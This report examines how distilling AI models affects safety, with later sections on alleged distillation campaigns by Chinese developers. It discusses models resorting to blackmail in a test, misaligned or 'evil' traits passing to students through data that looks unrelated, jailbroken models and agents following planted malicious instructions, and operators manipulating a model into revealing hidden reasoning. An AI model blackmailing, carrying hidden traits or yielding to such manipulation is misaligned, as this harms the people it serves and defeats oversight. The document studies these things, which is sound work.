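The models that gained most in reasoning also gave the most harmful answers, although three models are too few to establish a rule. The test counts even mild requests as harmful. One published question asks for the Spanish equivalent of the f-word, and s1.1 was rated unsafe for working it out. A 44-point increase on this test therefore does not mean that the model became 44 points more willing to help with a weapon.

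The comparison between DeepSeek's student and Qwen-32B-Instruct may also overstate the effect of distillation. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Huawei, lists the student as starting from the raw Qwen2.5-32B model, which had no instruction training and so may have refused few requests even before distillation.

The same difficulty affects *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a study from the telecoms company China Unicom. It compared all six R1 students with instruction-tuned versions of the models they came from, using risky questions in Chinese. Averaged over the six pairs, refusals fell only from 60.7% in the instruction-tuned models to 59.4% in the students, and harmful answers fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. For the two strongest Qwen models, however,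 harmful answers rose from zero to about 1%.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama student offers a fairer comparison, since both teams say it started from an instruction-tuned model. On the Chinese questions, it refused slightly more often than the original and gave half as many harmful answers. In Li and colleagues' English tests with adversarial prompts, its rate of unsafe responses rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. The teams name different versions of Llama as the starting point, which may explain part of the disagreement. A model can also answer plainly worded risky questions safely and still become much more vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Li and colleagues conclude that distilling reasoning generally degrades safety, but two of their other students resisted some adversarial prompts better than before distillation.

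### Is distillation worse than other training?

To find out how much of the loss comes from distillation itself, researchers need to train the same model in several ways. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, using small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models that already refused most harmful requests. Some students trained only on reference answers to about 15,000 harmless instructions, and others also learned to match the probabilities of a larger model from the same family.

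The researchers also trained some students without the usual chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's words from the model's. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each student answered, on the benchmark where distillation in the chat format did the most damage.

| Student and benchmark | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning, chat format | Distillation, plain format | Distillation, chat format |
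|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

Distillation weakened the safeguards of Gemma and Qwen about as much as ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions did. Only the Llama student lost clearly more from distillation. The losses were also much smaller on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, where no student answered more than 6% after distillation.

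Dropping the chat markers preserved more refusals but brought smaller gains in following instructions, so a developer has a reason to keep the markers. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's. Their figures suggest a narrower conclusion, because the large loss of refusals appeared only when both models saw the markers. When only one model saw them, Gemma answered between 16.9% and 18.3% of the SORRY-Bench requests, close to its original rate.

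A model's average refusal rate can also stay nearly the same while the questions it refuses change. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) examines questions that invite a stereotyped answer and that the original model declined. Training barely changed the students' overall refusal rate, but they began to give stereotyped answers to some of these questions. Where the original model refused reliably, this happened more after distillation than after fine-tuning on human-written answers.

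Earlier research offers an explanation for such losses. According to *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), refusals depend on particular regions of a model's parameters, and fine-tuning on unrelated material alters those regions, so the model partly forgets its safety training. This explanation applies whether or not the fine-tuning material comes from a teacher model.

Imitation may itself introduce a weakness. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that for some prompts, whether R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student refused depended on the first sentence of its reasoning. Openings with nearly the same meaning consistently led to opposite decisions. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the decision developed more gradually. The researchers suggest that a student trained on traces may learn to imitate deliberation without learning to use it, though the two models differ in many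 other ways.

### Copying refusals on purpose

A trailing developer that wants a teacher's refusals can get them by prompting the teacher. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that an R1 student gained 25.3% on safety tests after training on safety data from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The student's reasoning got worse, as happened in every such pairing of models from different families.

Training a student on a teacher's safe replies can also make the student easier to jailbreak. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that jailbreaks succeeded more often against three small models after they were fine-tuned on safe replies from OpenAI's o1-mini. When the training was repeated with simple refusals only, jailbreak success fell by 6.7 points for a Llama model and 1.7 points for a Qwen model, but still rose by 7.0 points for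 a Gemma model. All three got worse at school mathematics.

Training on Huang, Hu and colleagues' short refusals weakened reasoning even more, leaving s1.1 with a lower science score than the Qwen model had before any reasoning training. The loss depends on the training recipe, however. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and its six students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety material with reasoning, and raised the refusal rate by 18.4 points without markedly weakening their reasoning. A follower can therefore restore refusals with or without the original teacher's help.

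### Subliminal learning

Refusals are behaviour that a developer can look for in the data. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

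1. The researchers give the teacher a hidden instruction, for example that it loves cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They delete every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune the student on what remains, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that the same procedure can pass on misaligned and unsafe behaviour. But Scientific American reported that the procedure worked only when the teacher and student were very similar, for example when both came from the same base model. Nature Asia gives the example of a GPT-4.1 teacher with a GPT-4.1 student.

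A preference for cats may pass to the student through lists of numbers because the two models share a base. The hidden instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to produce. Learning to match those tendencies moves the student's parameters towards a state in which it behaves like the teacher. If both models started from the same parameters, that state may also include the preference for cats. A student with different parameters can learn the same numbers through changes unrelated to cats.

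Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that the researchers might have failed to remove some meaningful references to the trait from the data. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but maintain that the effect occurs without such references.

Nief and colleagues raise a more technical objection. Many researchers fine-tune models with LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on. In their tests on open models, the effect was strongest at a certain add-on size, which varied by animal, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

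The transfer also depended on the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A Qwen student acquired a preference for wolves when trained with its usual instructions in place. Tested with the same instructions, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. Without them, it did so in 12.9%. The researchers call subliminal learning a fragile channel for passing on behaviour. They could not check this for OpenAI's models because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

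More data can make the effect stronger. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a teacher instructed to be evil, whose students were trained only on unrelated material. As the amount of material grew, the students' share of unsafe answers to open-ended questions rose from 2.0% to 33.7%. They opened their replies to harmful requests with a refusal such as "Sorry" about as often as before, so a developer that tested only for refusals would have missed the problem.

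Records of agents at work can also carry unsafe habits, even after filtering. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), the actions left in the filtered records were on average less consequential than those of an ordinary model, so a student that simply copied them would have become more cautious. The records still differed in style, with plans of about 9 to 14 words from the biased teacher and about 65 from the ordinary model.

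The most important condition for the dispute over Chinese models is that the teacher and student share a base model. A company that pre-trains its own model does not start from Claude's or GPT's parameters, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* reports substantially weaker transfer between different models. If subliminal learning were the only way to inherit a trait, followers' models would probably inherit little.

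### Traits that cross between model families

In 2026, Josh Engels, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that some traits do pass between different models. Their paper, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, traces three odd habits of Gemini. Gemini sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, it expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, and it resorts to blackmail in a contrived test. In that test, a model with access to a company's email finds evidence of an affair that it could use as leverage.

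The researchers fine-tuned copies of the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only which teacher model or models produced the answers. The teachers were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1 and the mixture of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 used to train the open model Olmo 3. The students' rates of blackmail and confusion about dates rose and fell with their teachers' rates. Their rates of distress did not, and seemed to depend more on the prompts.

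The researchers then tried to remove the two inherited habits. About 5% of the prompts involved role-play, and about 7% led to an answer that mentioned a date. Deleting the role-play prompts barely changed blackmail, and deleting the date prompts barely changed date confusion. But when the researchers kept those prompts and replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's, the habit went away. They suspect that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a part, and that the student learns this readiness from the remaining answers unless other examples teach it something different. Using Gemini's answers to only 89 prompts was enough to increase blackmail. These prompts all came from a safety dataset, and Gemini or Olmo's teachers had refused each of them.

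Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not start from the same parameters, and the student blackmailed more often than its teacher but doubted the date less often. Google DeepMind takes both facts as evidence that subliminal learning was not the cause. The study therefore extends the concern to students whose base model differs from the teacher's, as a trailing developer's usually does.

Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, repeated the work with models that anyone can obtain. In one experiment, the teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, whose answers denied documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests about 44% of the time. The rate for the student, a small Llama model, rose from about 1% before training to about 35% afterwards, even though Conmy had removed the only 4 of the 20,000 training examples that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects. When he added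 660 questions about China with honest answers from a Gemma model, the rate fell to about 5%. A Western developer's model could pick up censorship in this way if it is trained on a Chinese model's ordinary answers.

Blackmail also passed from a Gemma teacher to Nvidia's Nemotron, whose blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, while replacing the answers with another model's cut it to 8.7%. But the same Gemma teacher, which blackmailed in nearly every trial, passed almost none of this behavior on to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Conmy could not explain the difference.

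The evidence closest to Anthropic's concern comes from *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026). Tang and Yen trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people when this served its goal, and another to avoid it. Both copies then acted as teachers by answering ordinary science and knowledge questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly. Students with different base models trained on these answers and then took a test in which a manager must choose between an operational goal and someone's safety.

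A Qwen2.5-7B student chose safety in 58.7% of cases when trained by the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31.0% when trained by the harm-accepting one. The figures for IBM's Granite were 51.5% and 28.1%. The effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and Granite students showed hardly any.

Part of the signal lay in about 2% of the text, at places where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. Many of these were common words such as "how" and "rather". Excluding these places from training reduced the gap between the Qwen students from 27.7 points to 19.6, and between the Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5. After distillation, supervised fine-tuning on safety examples made the students less careful. Safety training with preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, made them more careful, but a student of the harm-accepting teacher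 still chose safety less often than a student of the unmodified teacher given the same training.

Tang and Yen found no consistent difference between students on tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The two teachers refused at almost the same rate, so the students had little difference to inherit, and the result does not show that refusals fail to pass from teacher to student. The experiment does show that students can inherit caution as well as recklessness. With the Qwen teachers, students of the harm-avoiding version became more careful than before training, but also more hesitant when only property was at stake. A model distilled from Claude might likewise keep some of Claude's caution while losing its refusals and outside filters.

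A trailing developer would have trouble finding out what other traits its model had inherited. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing checks for subliminal traits require the tester to know which trait to look for. It proposes comparing how a student's parameters change across several training sets and searching for a component common to those changes.

### Government tests of finished Chinese models

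The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests Chinese models directly. It had issued five reports on them since January 2025, according to Just Security. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, the company's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

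A newer Chinese model did better in some respects. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of the 30 cyberattack requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when they gave it ten tasks that stated no malicious purpose and involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American ones.

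In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations, and its safeguards did not block either.

In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, the American models ran with their providers' filters on, while CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them without filters. This comparison is realistic for someone choosing which model to misuse, and it probably understates the risk from open weights, since anyone who has the weights can remove the remaining refusals. But it doesn't separate the effect of the filters from the effect of safety training.

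The results are even weaker evidence about distillation. A finished model's refusals depend on its pre-training, any model outputs it learned from, its reinforcement learning and how much safety training its developer gave it. CAISI compared models from different companies, which differ in all of these. DeepSeek's 94% could result from distillation that weakened refusals or from a developer that made little effort to train them. GLM-5.2's better resistance to jailbreaks suggests that the developer's effort matters, but separating the two causes would require testing a version of each model from before any distillation.

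## What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic report from their own traffic

A finished model reveals little about how its developer trained it. The company that owns the suspected teacher has more direct evidence, because it can examine the requests its customers send. Since January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have used their records to allege unauthorised distillation. The first allegations came without numbers. By September 2026 Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges in three months to a single company, Alibaba. (An exchange is one request to a model and the reply to it.)

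### OpenAI and DeepSeek

In late 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, noticed people they believed were connected with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. The two companies investigated and blocked accounts they suspected of distillation. This became public in late January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, when Bloomberg reported the Microsoft investigation and OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek.

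OpenAI did not describe that evidence or say how many accounts or requests were involved, and it said only that DeepSeek "may have" distilled its models. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, went further and told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence", but he did not present it either. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, cites the interview as an early instance of the charge.

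In a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to query American models and collect the outputs, in a passage that Just Security quotes. It also described accounts connected with DeepSeek staff that used intermediaries to hide where their requests came from. According to Wildeford, OpenAI reported that Chinese actors were trying to recreate its whole training process. The memo identifies a group of people and a purpose, which the 2025 statements did not. But without a count of exchanges, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's outputs made up a large or a trivial part of DeepSeek's training data.

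DeepSeek came closest to replying in its R1 paper, where it attributed the OpenAI answers in its training data to ordinary web pages. That could explain why a DeepSeek model sometimes sounds like ChatGPT, but it does not address the claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs.

### Google and Anthropic publish counts

The same month, Google's threat intelligence group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out reasoning it normally condenses. The prompts covered many kinds of task, and Google inferred that the operators wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it recognised the campaign while it was under way and protected the reasoning traces.

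*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) includes Google among the companies that accused Chinese developers that February. But Google's description of this campaign did not name the operators or any company, so nobody was in a position to reply.

Anthropic named three developers on 23 February and said it had "high confidence" in each attribution. It based the attributions on internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and technical infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. The table below summarises Anthropic's findings.

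| Developer | Exchanges | What the requests sought | Specific grounds for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, politically safe versions of sensitive questions | Request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision | Request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
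| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Infrastructure, and timing that fitted MiniMax's public product plans |

The three campaigns used about 24,000 accounts, with an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could reach that number, so an account would not necessarily stand out by volume. Anthropic instead looked for signs that accounts were being operated together. The DeepSeek accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times.

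In distillation, a student model usually copies a teacher's answers, but DeepSeek also used Claude for other tasks. It asked Claude to do rubric-based grading and to rewrite questions about dissidents or party leaders so they would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the rewritten questions to train its own models to steer conversations away from forbidden subjects.

Anthropic did not publish the underlying logs, the dates of the campaigns, the Claude models involved or the number of tokens. None of the three accused companies had responded to the allegations or to requests for comment when TechInformed published its report. Fortune (2026) treated the disclosure as part of a much older argument about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic's case for fraud rests largely on how the customers got their accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in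 China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so these customers had to conceal who they were to get access.

### What the counts amount to in tokens and dollars

The number of exchanges is hard to interpret without their length. A short answer with some working might take 2,000 tokens, and a long piece of reasoning 10,000. Anthropic's list price for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its mid-range model in late 2025, was $15 per million tokens of output. Treating every token as output gives these totals:

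| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens at 2,000 each | Cost | Tokens at 10,000 each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | $4,500 | 1.5 billion | $22,500 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | $102,000 | 34 billion | $510,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | $390,000 | 130 billion | $1.95 million |

These are rough estimates. Every figure would be two-thirds higher at the price of Claude Opus 4.5, the more capable model, which cost $25 per million output tokens. Input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens, but coding agents send many of them because each request may include much of the work so far. Buyers who went through resellers may have paid less than the list price.

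MiniMax's campaign was about 87 times as large as DeepSeek's. MiniMax's exchanges would contain 2.6 to 13 times as many tokens as the OpenThoughts 3 dataset, which has about 10 billion. That would be enough to supply a substantial part of the examples for fine-tuning a large model. DeepSeek's exchanges would contain 3% to 15% as many tokens as OpenThoughts 3.

DeepSeek's total is also small compared with the amount of data it has used in training. It trained the smaller models distilled from R1 on 800,000 samples, more than five times the number of exchanges that Anthropic counted. Its reinforcement learning run on a 32-billion-parameter model involved over 5 million attempts, and Claude could have graded only about 3% of them even if every exchange had been used for grading. Given these figures, the campaign looks more like an experiment by one team, or an effort to fill a particular gap,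 than the main source of a frontier model's ability.

A small campaign can still be useful, as the s1 experiment showed with only 1,000 traces. The low estimates count against the idea that DeepSeek copied Claude wholesale, but they do not show that it gained nothing. They also don't bear on OpenAI's allegations, which concern a different teacher model and include no numbers.

Agent tasks complicate the comparison further, because fixing one software bug may take dozens of requests. If each task takes 50 requests, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges amount to 260,000 completed tasks, and 150,000 exchanges amount to 3,000.

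### The charge against Alibaba

In late June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of what it called the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. Uren reports that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That was more than twice MiniMax's total. The exchanges averaged about 640,000 a day, but only about 26 a day per account.

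On the same assumptions, Alibaba would have collected between 58 billion and 288 billion tokens, worth about $0.9 million to $4.3 million at the Sonnet price. Piyush Sharma, who runs the security company Tuskira, told CyberScoop that with so much volume "the goal was clearly replication". The volume makes casual use unlikely, but it cannot establish the purpose by itself.

Anthropic's newer figures are far higher. Its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, attributes campaigns since February to seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them.

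| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts, where given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in a network that relayed customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
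| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

The Alibaba figure covers some of the same period as the June accusation, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice. At its peak, Alibaba's traffic reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or over 800 per account, a far higher rate than the June averages.

DeepSeek's July figure averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, a rate at which the company would have passed its entire February total in just over four hours. Two weeks at that rate would yield between 24 billion and 121 billion tokens. By mid-2026 the volume was large enough to matter to DeepSeek's models, however much or little Claude had contributed to earlier ones.

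### Exchanges that are not training examples

The September totals are not a direct measure of training data, because the developers used Claude for several purposes. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's replies as if they came from Kimi. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Opus, then the most capable Claude line in wide use. DeepSeek reportedly did the same with requests from selected customers who used its models through outside coding tools.

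Relayed exchanges first serve a customer. Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them for training but doesn't estimate how many. The saved exchanges may be especially valuable because good prompts are hard to get and these prompts came from people doing real work.

Xiaomi also used its customers' sessions, but replayed them to Claude afterwards and did not show customers the results. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to attract foreign programmers whose sessions it could use. As evidence, Anthropic notes that most of the requests to Claude began as the trial was ending. But Xiaomi might have offered the trial for ordinary commercial reasons and only later decided to reuse the sessions.

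Zhipu used much of its traffic to process material it already had. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to the company during ten days in June and says most of them were used to clean distilled outputs. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges that passed through a tool for tidying extracted reasoning. If one original answer went through several rounds of cleaning, there would be far fewer separate training examples than exchanges. Zhipu also had Claude grade answers, filter data and write tasks with solutions and tests, so its distillation covered most of the uses of a teacher model described earlier.

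Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu tried to collect examples of cybersecurity work from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Anthropic says that Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt. Zhipu's employees judged that safeguards were weaker on another American developer's leading model and on the older Opus 4.6, so they turned to those instead, using Opus mainly for grading. If this is accurate, Anthropic's safeguards protected Fable, but Zhipu could continue with a competitor's model.

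The relayed requests also let Anthropic see what other companies' customers were sending. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably connected with the Chinese army, sent camera footage of a tracked individual. The requests also included working passwords for a Russian government database. These customers apparently thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek. The details indicate that Anthropic could inspect the traffic closely, although it has published only descriptions of the exchanges.

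### Proxy resellers

Chinese developers mostly reached Claude through proxy resellers, known in China as "transfer stations", which sell access to closed models and hide who is using them. The resellers also serve a large market unrelated to distillation, because programmers, companies and researchers in China want models that Anthropic does not sell there. According to Anthropic, the resellers open thousands of accounts under false identities and pay with stolen or fake cards. Some use access keys stolen from legitimate customers.

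This arrangement makes blocking difficult. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. New accounts replaced those Anthropic banned. When Anthropic later shut down one pool of accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another.

It also makes attribution less certain. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In an unrelated investigation of biological research, Anthropic found an account that looked like one user but relayed messages for more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic therefore can't assign an exchange to a developer by account alone and has to examine the content of the request, the data attached to it and the pattern it belongs to. When those are ambiguous, the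 count for a developer may include other people's traffic.

The count can also be too low. Many resellers save their users' conversations and some sell them, usually without the users' knowledge. Anthropic says SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts it bought from data vendors. A developer that buys transcripts doesn't have to send Claude any requests, so Anthropic's logs would show only the original users. Blocking the developer's accounts would not stop it from buying more transcripts.

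MiniMax reportedly created its own reseller through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set it up to collect exchanges with those models for training. That is plausible, but the hidden ownership is more suspicious than the choice of models, since a reseller would have a commercial reason to stock only American models when Chinese customers can buy the Chinese ones openly.

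### OpenAI's account of the Moonshot campaign

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that operators had tried since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning traces, which it calls "protected reasoning". The operators manipulated the model into showing the reasoning in a readable form, without breaking the encryption or entering a database.

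Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that activity grew slowly until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when the company said it had fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, also describes the 16,000 prompts as extraction requests, so the figure is not a count of the traces that the operators obtained.

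Anthropic's totals are in the millions, but the operators behind these requests wanted the model's exact reasoning, which is more valuable than ordinary answers. Bespoke-32B, one of the more successful students discussed earlier, trained on only 17,000 examples from R1. If most of the 16,000 prompts succeeded, two days of the campaign could have produced about as many examples from a much stronger teacher. The published figures give no success rate, so this is an upper estimate of what the operators gained.

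OpenAI said that individuals working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity. It called the activity "consistent with" distillation and said it did not know whether all of it was related. Some news reports were less careful than OpenAI. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) summarised the post as an accusation that Moonshot had carried out wide-scale distillation to improve its models.

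Johnson notes that the post cites no technical evidence for naming Moonshot, and OpenAI declined to tell him more "for security reasons". This is a reasonable concern, since explaining how a company recognises an operator would help the operator avoid detection next time. But it leaves readers with only OpenAI's word that the operator was Moonshot. Johnson had asked Moonshot for comment when his article appeared, and in July the company had not answered CyberScoop's questions about an earlier accusation.

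US officials made that earlier accusation, alleging that Moonshot had used Anthropic's models to build Kimi K3. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that there was no evidence for it, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. But innovation doesn't rule out distillation, because a developer could design an original model and still use Claude's outputs to fine-tune it.

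The Chinese government has responded more directly than the accused companies. After a US advisory in September on distillation by Chinese developers, China's Ministry of Commerce said the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry also called distillation a neutral and widely used technique. The American companies agree with that description, but their complaint is about unauthorised collection through false accounts.

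In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that a growing group of Chinese customers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, were trying to extract the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had released Astra in early September, more than a month after stopping the July campaign. If the report is right, stopping that campaign did not end the attempts, and followers moved to a new leading model within weeks of its release. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented distillation as a safety problem and emphasized the value of exact reasoning traces for cyber operations.

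### What request logs can establish

Logs record what a customer asked and what the model answered, but normally not how the customer used the answers. A developer might use them to train or test its own model, build a product or serve customers. Even proof that it trained on them would not show how much that improved its model.

Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, and that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its internal infrastructure. A developer that asks Claude to work on its training code shows that code to Anthropic, so Anthropic may have much better evidence of training than a count of exchanges. It has not published excerpts. Anthropic also states as fact that Claude's reasoning helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it gives no supporting data and does not say how much of the training material came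 from Claude.

Anthropic says its own research found that distillation brought large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contained little on those subjects. Both claims matter for whether followers can learn what a leader tries to restrict. But Anthropic has not published the models, scores or methods behind them, so they are weaker evidence than the open experiments on smaller student models.

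The accusers also have an interest in the outcome because they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic has also long supported controls on chip exports, and it argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for them. These interests do not make the counts false, and inventing counts would be risky for a company that shares its findings with governments and cloud providers. But Anthropic decides which accounts belong to a campaign and which exchanges qualify as distillation, and outsiders cannot reproduce either decision.

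The companies' reports partly corroborate each other. Anthropic and OpenAI both name Moonshot, date its activity to July 2026, and describe attempts to recover hidden reasoning through similar weaknesses. Outside researchers reported such a weakness to OpenAI in August, so OpenAI's account is not the only evidence that it existed. The attributions to Moonshot are not fully independent, because Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI developers and one company's suspicion could have influenced the other's.

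Heavy use for other purposes can resemble distillation. According to Anthropic, a Chinese studio used Claude in April 2026 to deceive users of its dating apps with thousands of fake personas. The personas produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks through the same kind of proxy infrastructure, more than 15 times the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February. Testing can also generate many requests. A developer that runs Claude on 500 software problems, with 50 requests for each, will send 25,000 requests, and six such tests would match DeepSeek's total. Requests to reconstruct hidden reasoning are harder to explain as testing, so for small campaigns the content of the requests is better evidence of distillation than their number.

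MiniMax's conduct is also difficult to explain as testing. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company comparing models would try a new one quickly, but it would have little reason to move so much of a sustained stream of coding requests to it. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it did not have to infer the distillation later from similarities between the two companies' models.

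The sudden switch to the new model would be weaker evidence of a plan to copy it if some of the traffic came from MiniMax's reseller, because ordinary customers also move quickly to a new model. Anthropic revealed the reseller in September and has not said whether it was operating during the earlier campaign. If it was, some of the 13 million exchanges may have been requests that customers chose to make, though MiniMax could still have saved them for training.

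## What government findings, published papers and the models themselves show

A provider's logs seldom show what trailing developers did with its models' answers, so outsiders have to rely on government findings, those developers' own publications and tests of the finished models.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their publication, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), puts the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The teacher models were versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok.

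| Company | Period | Teacher models listed | Student models and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five OpenAI models, Grok 4 | R1 and V3: legal tasks, writing, question answering, work as an agent |
| Moonshot | Since mid-2025 | Six versions of Claude including Fable 5, seven OpenAI models, four Google models, Grok Code Fast-1 | Kimi K2 and K3: software engineering, mathematics |
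| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Qwen: software engineering, customer-service dialogue, images and characters |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus, Gemini 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | M2: reasoning, software engineering |
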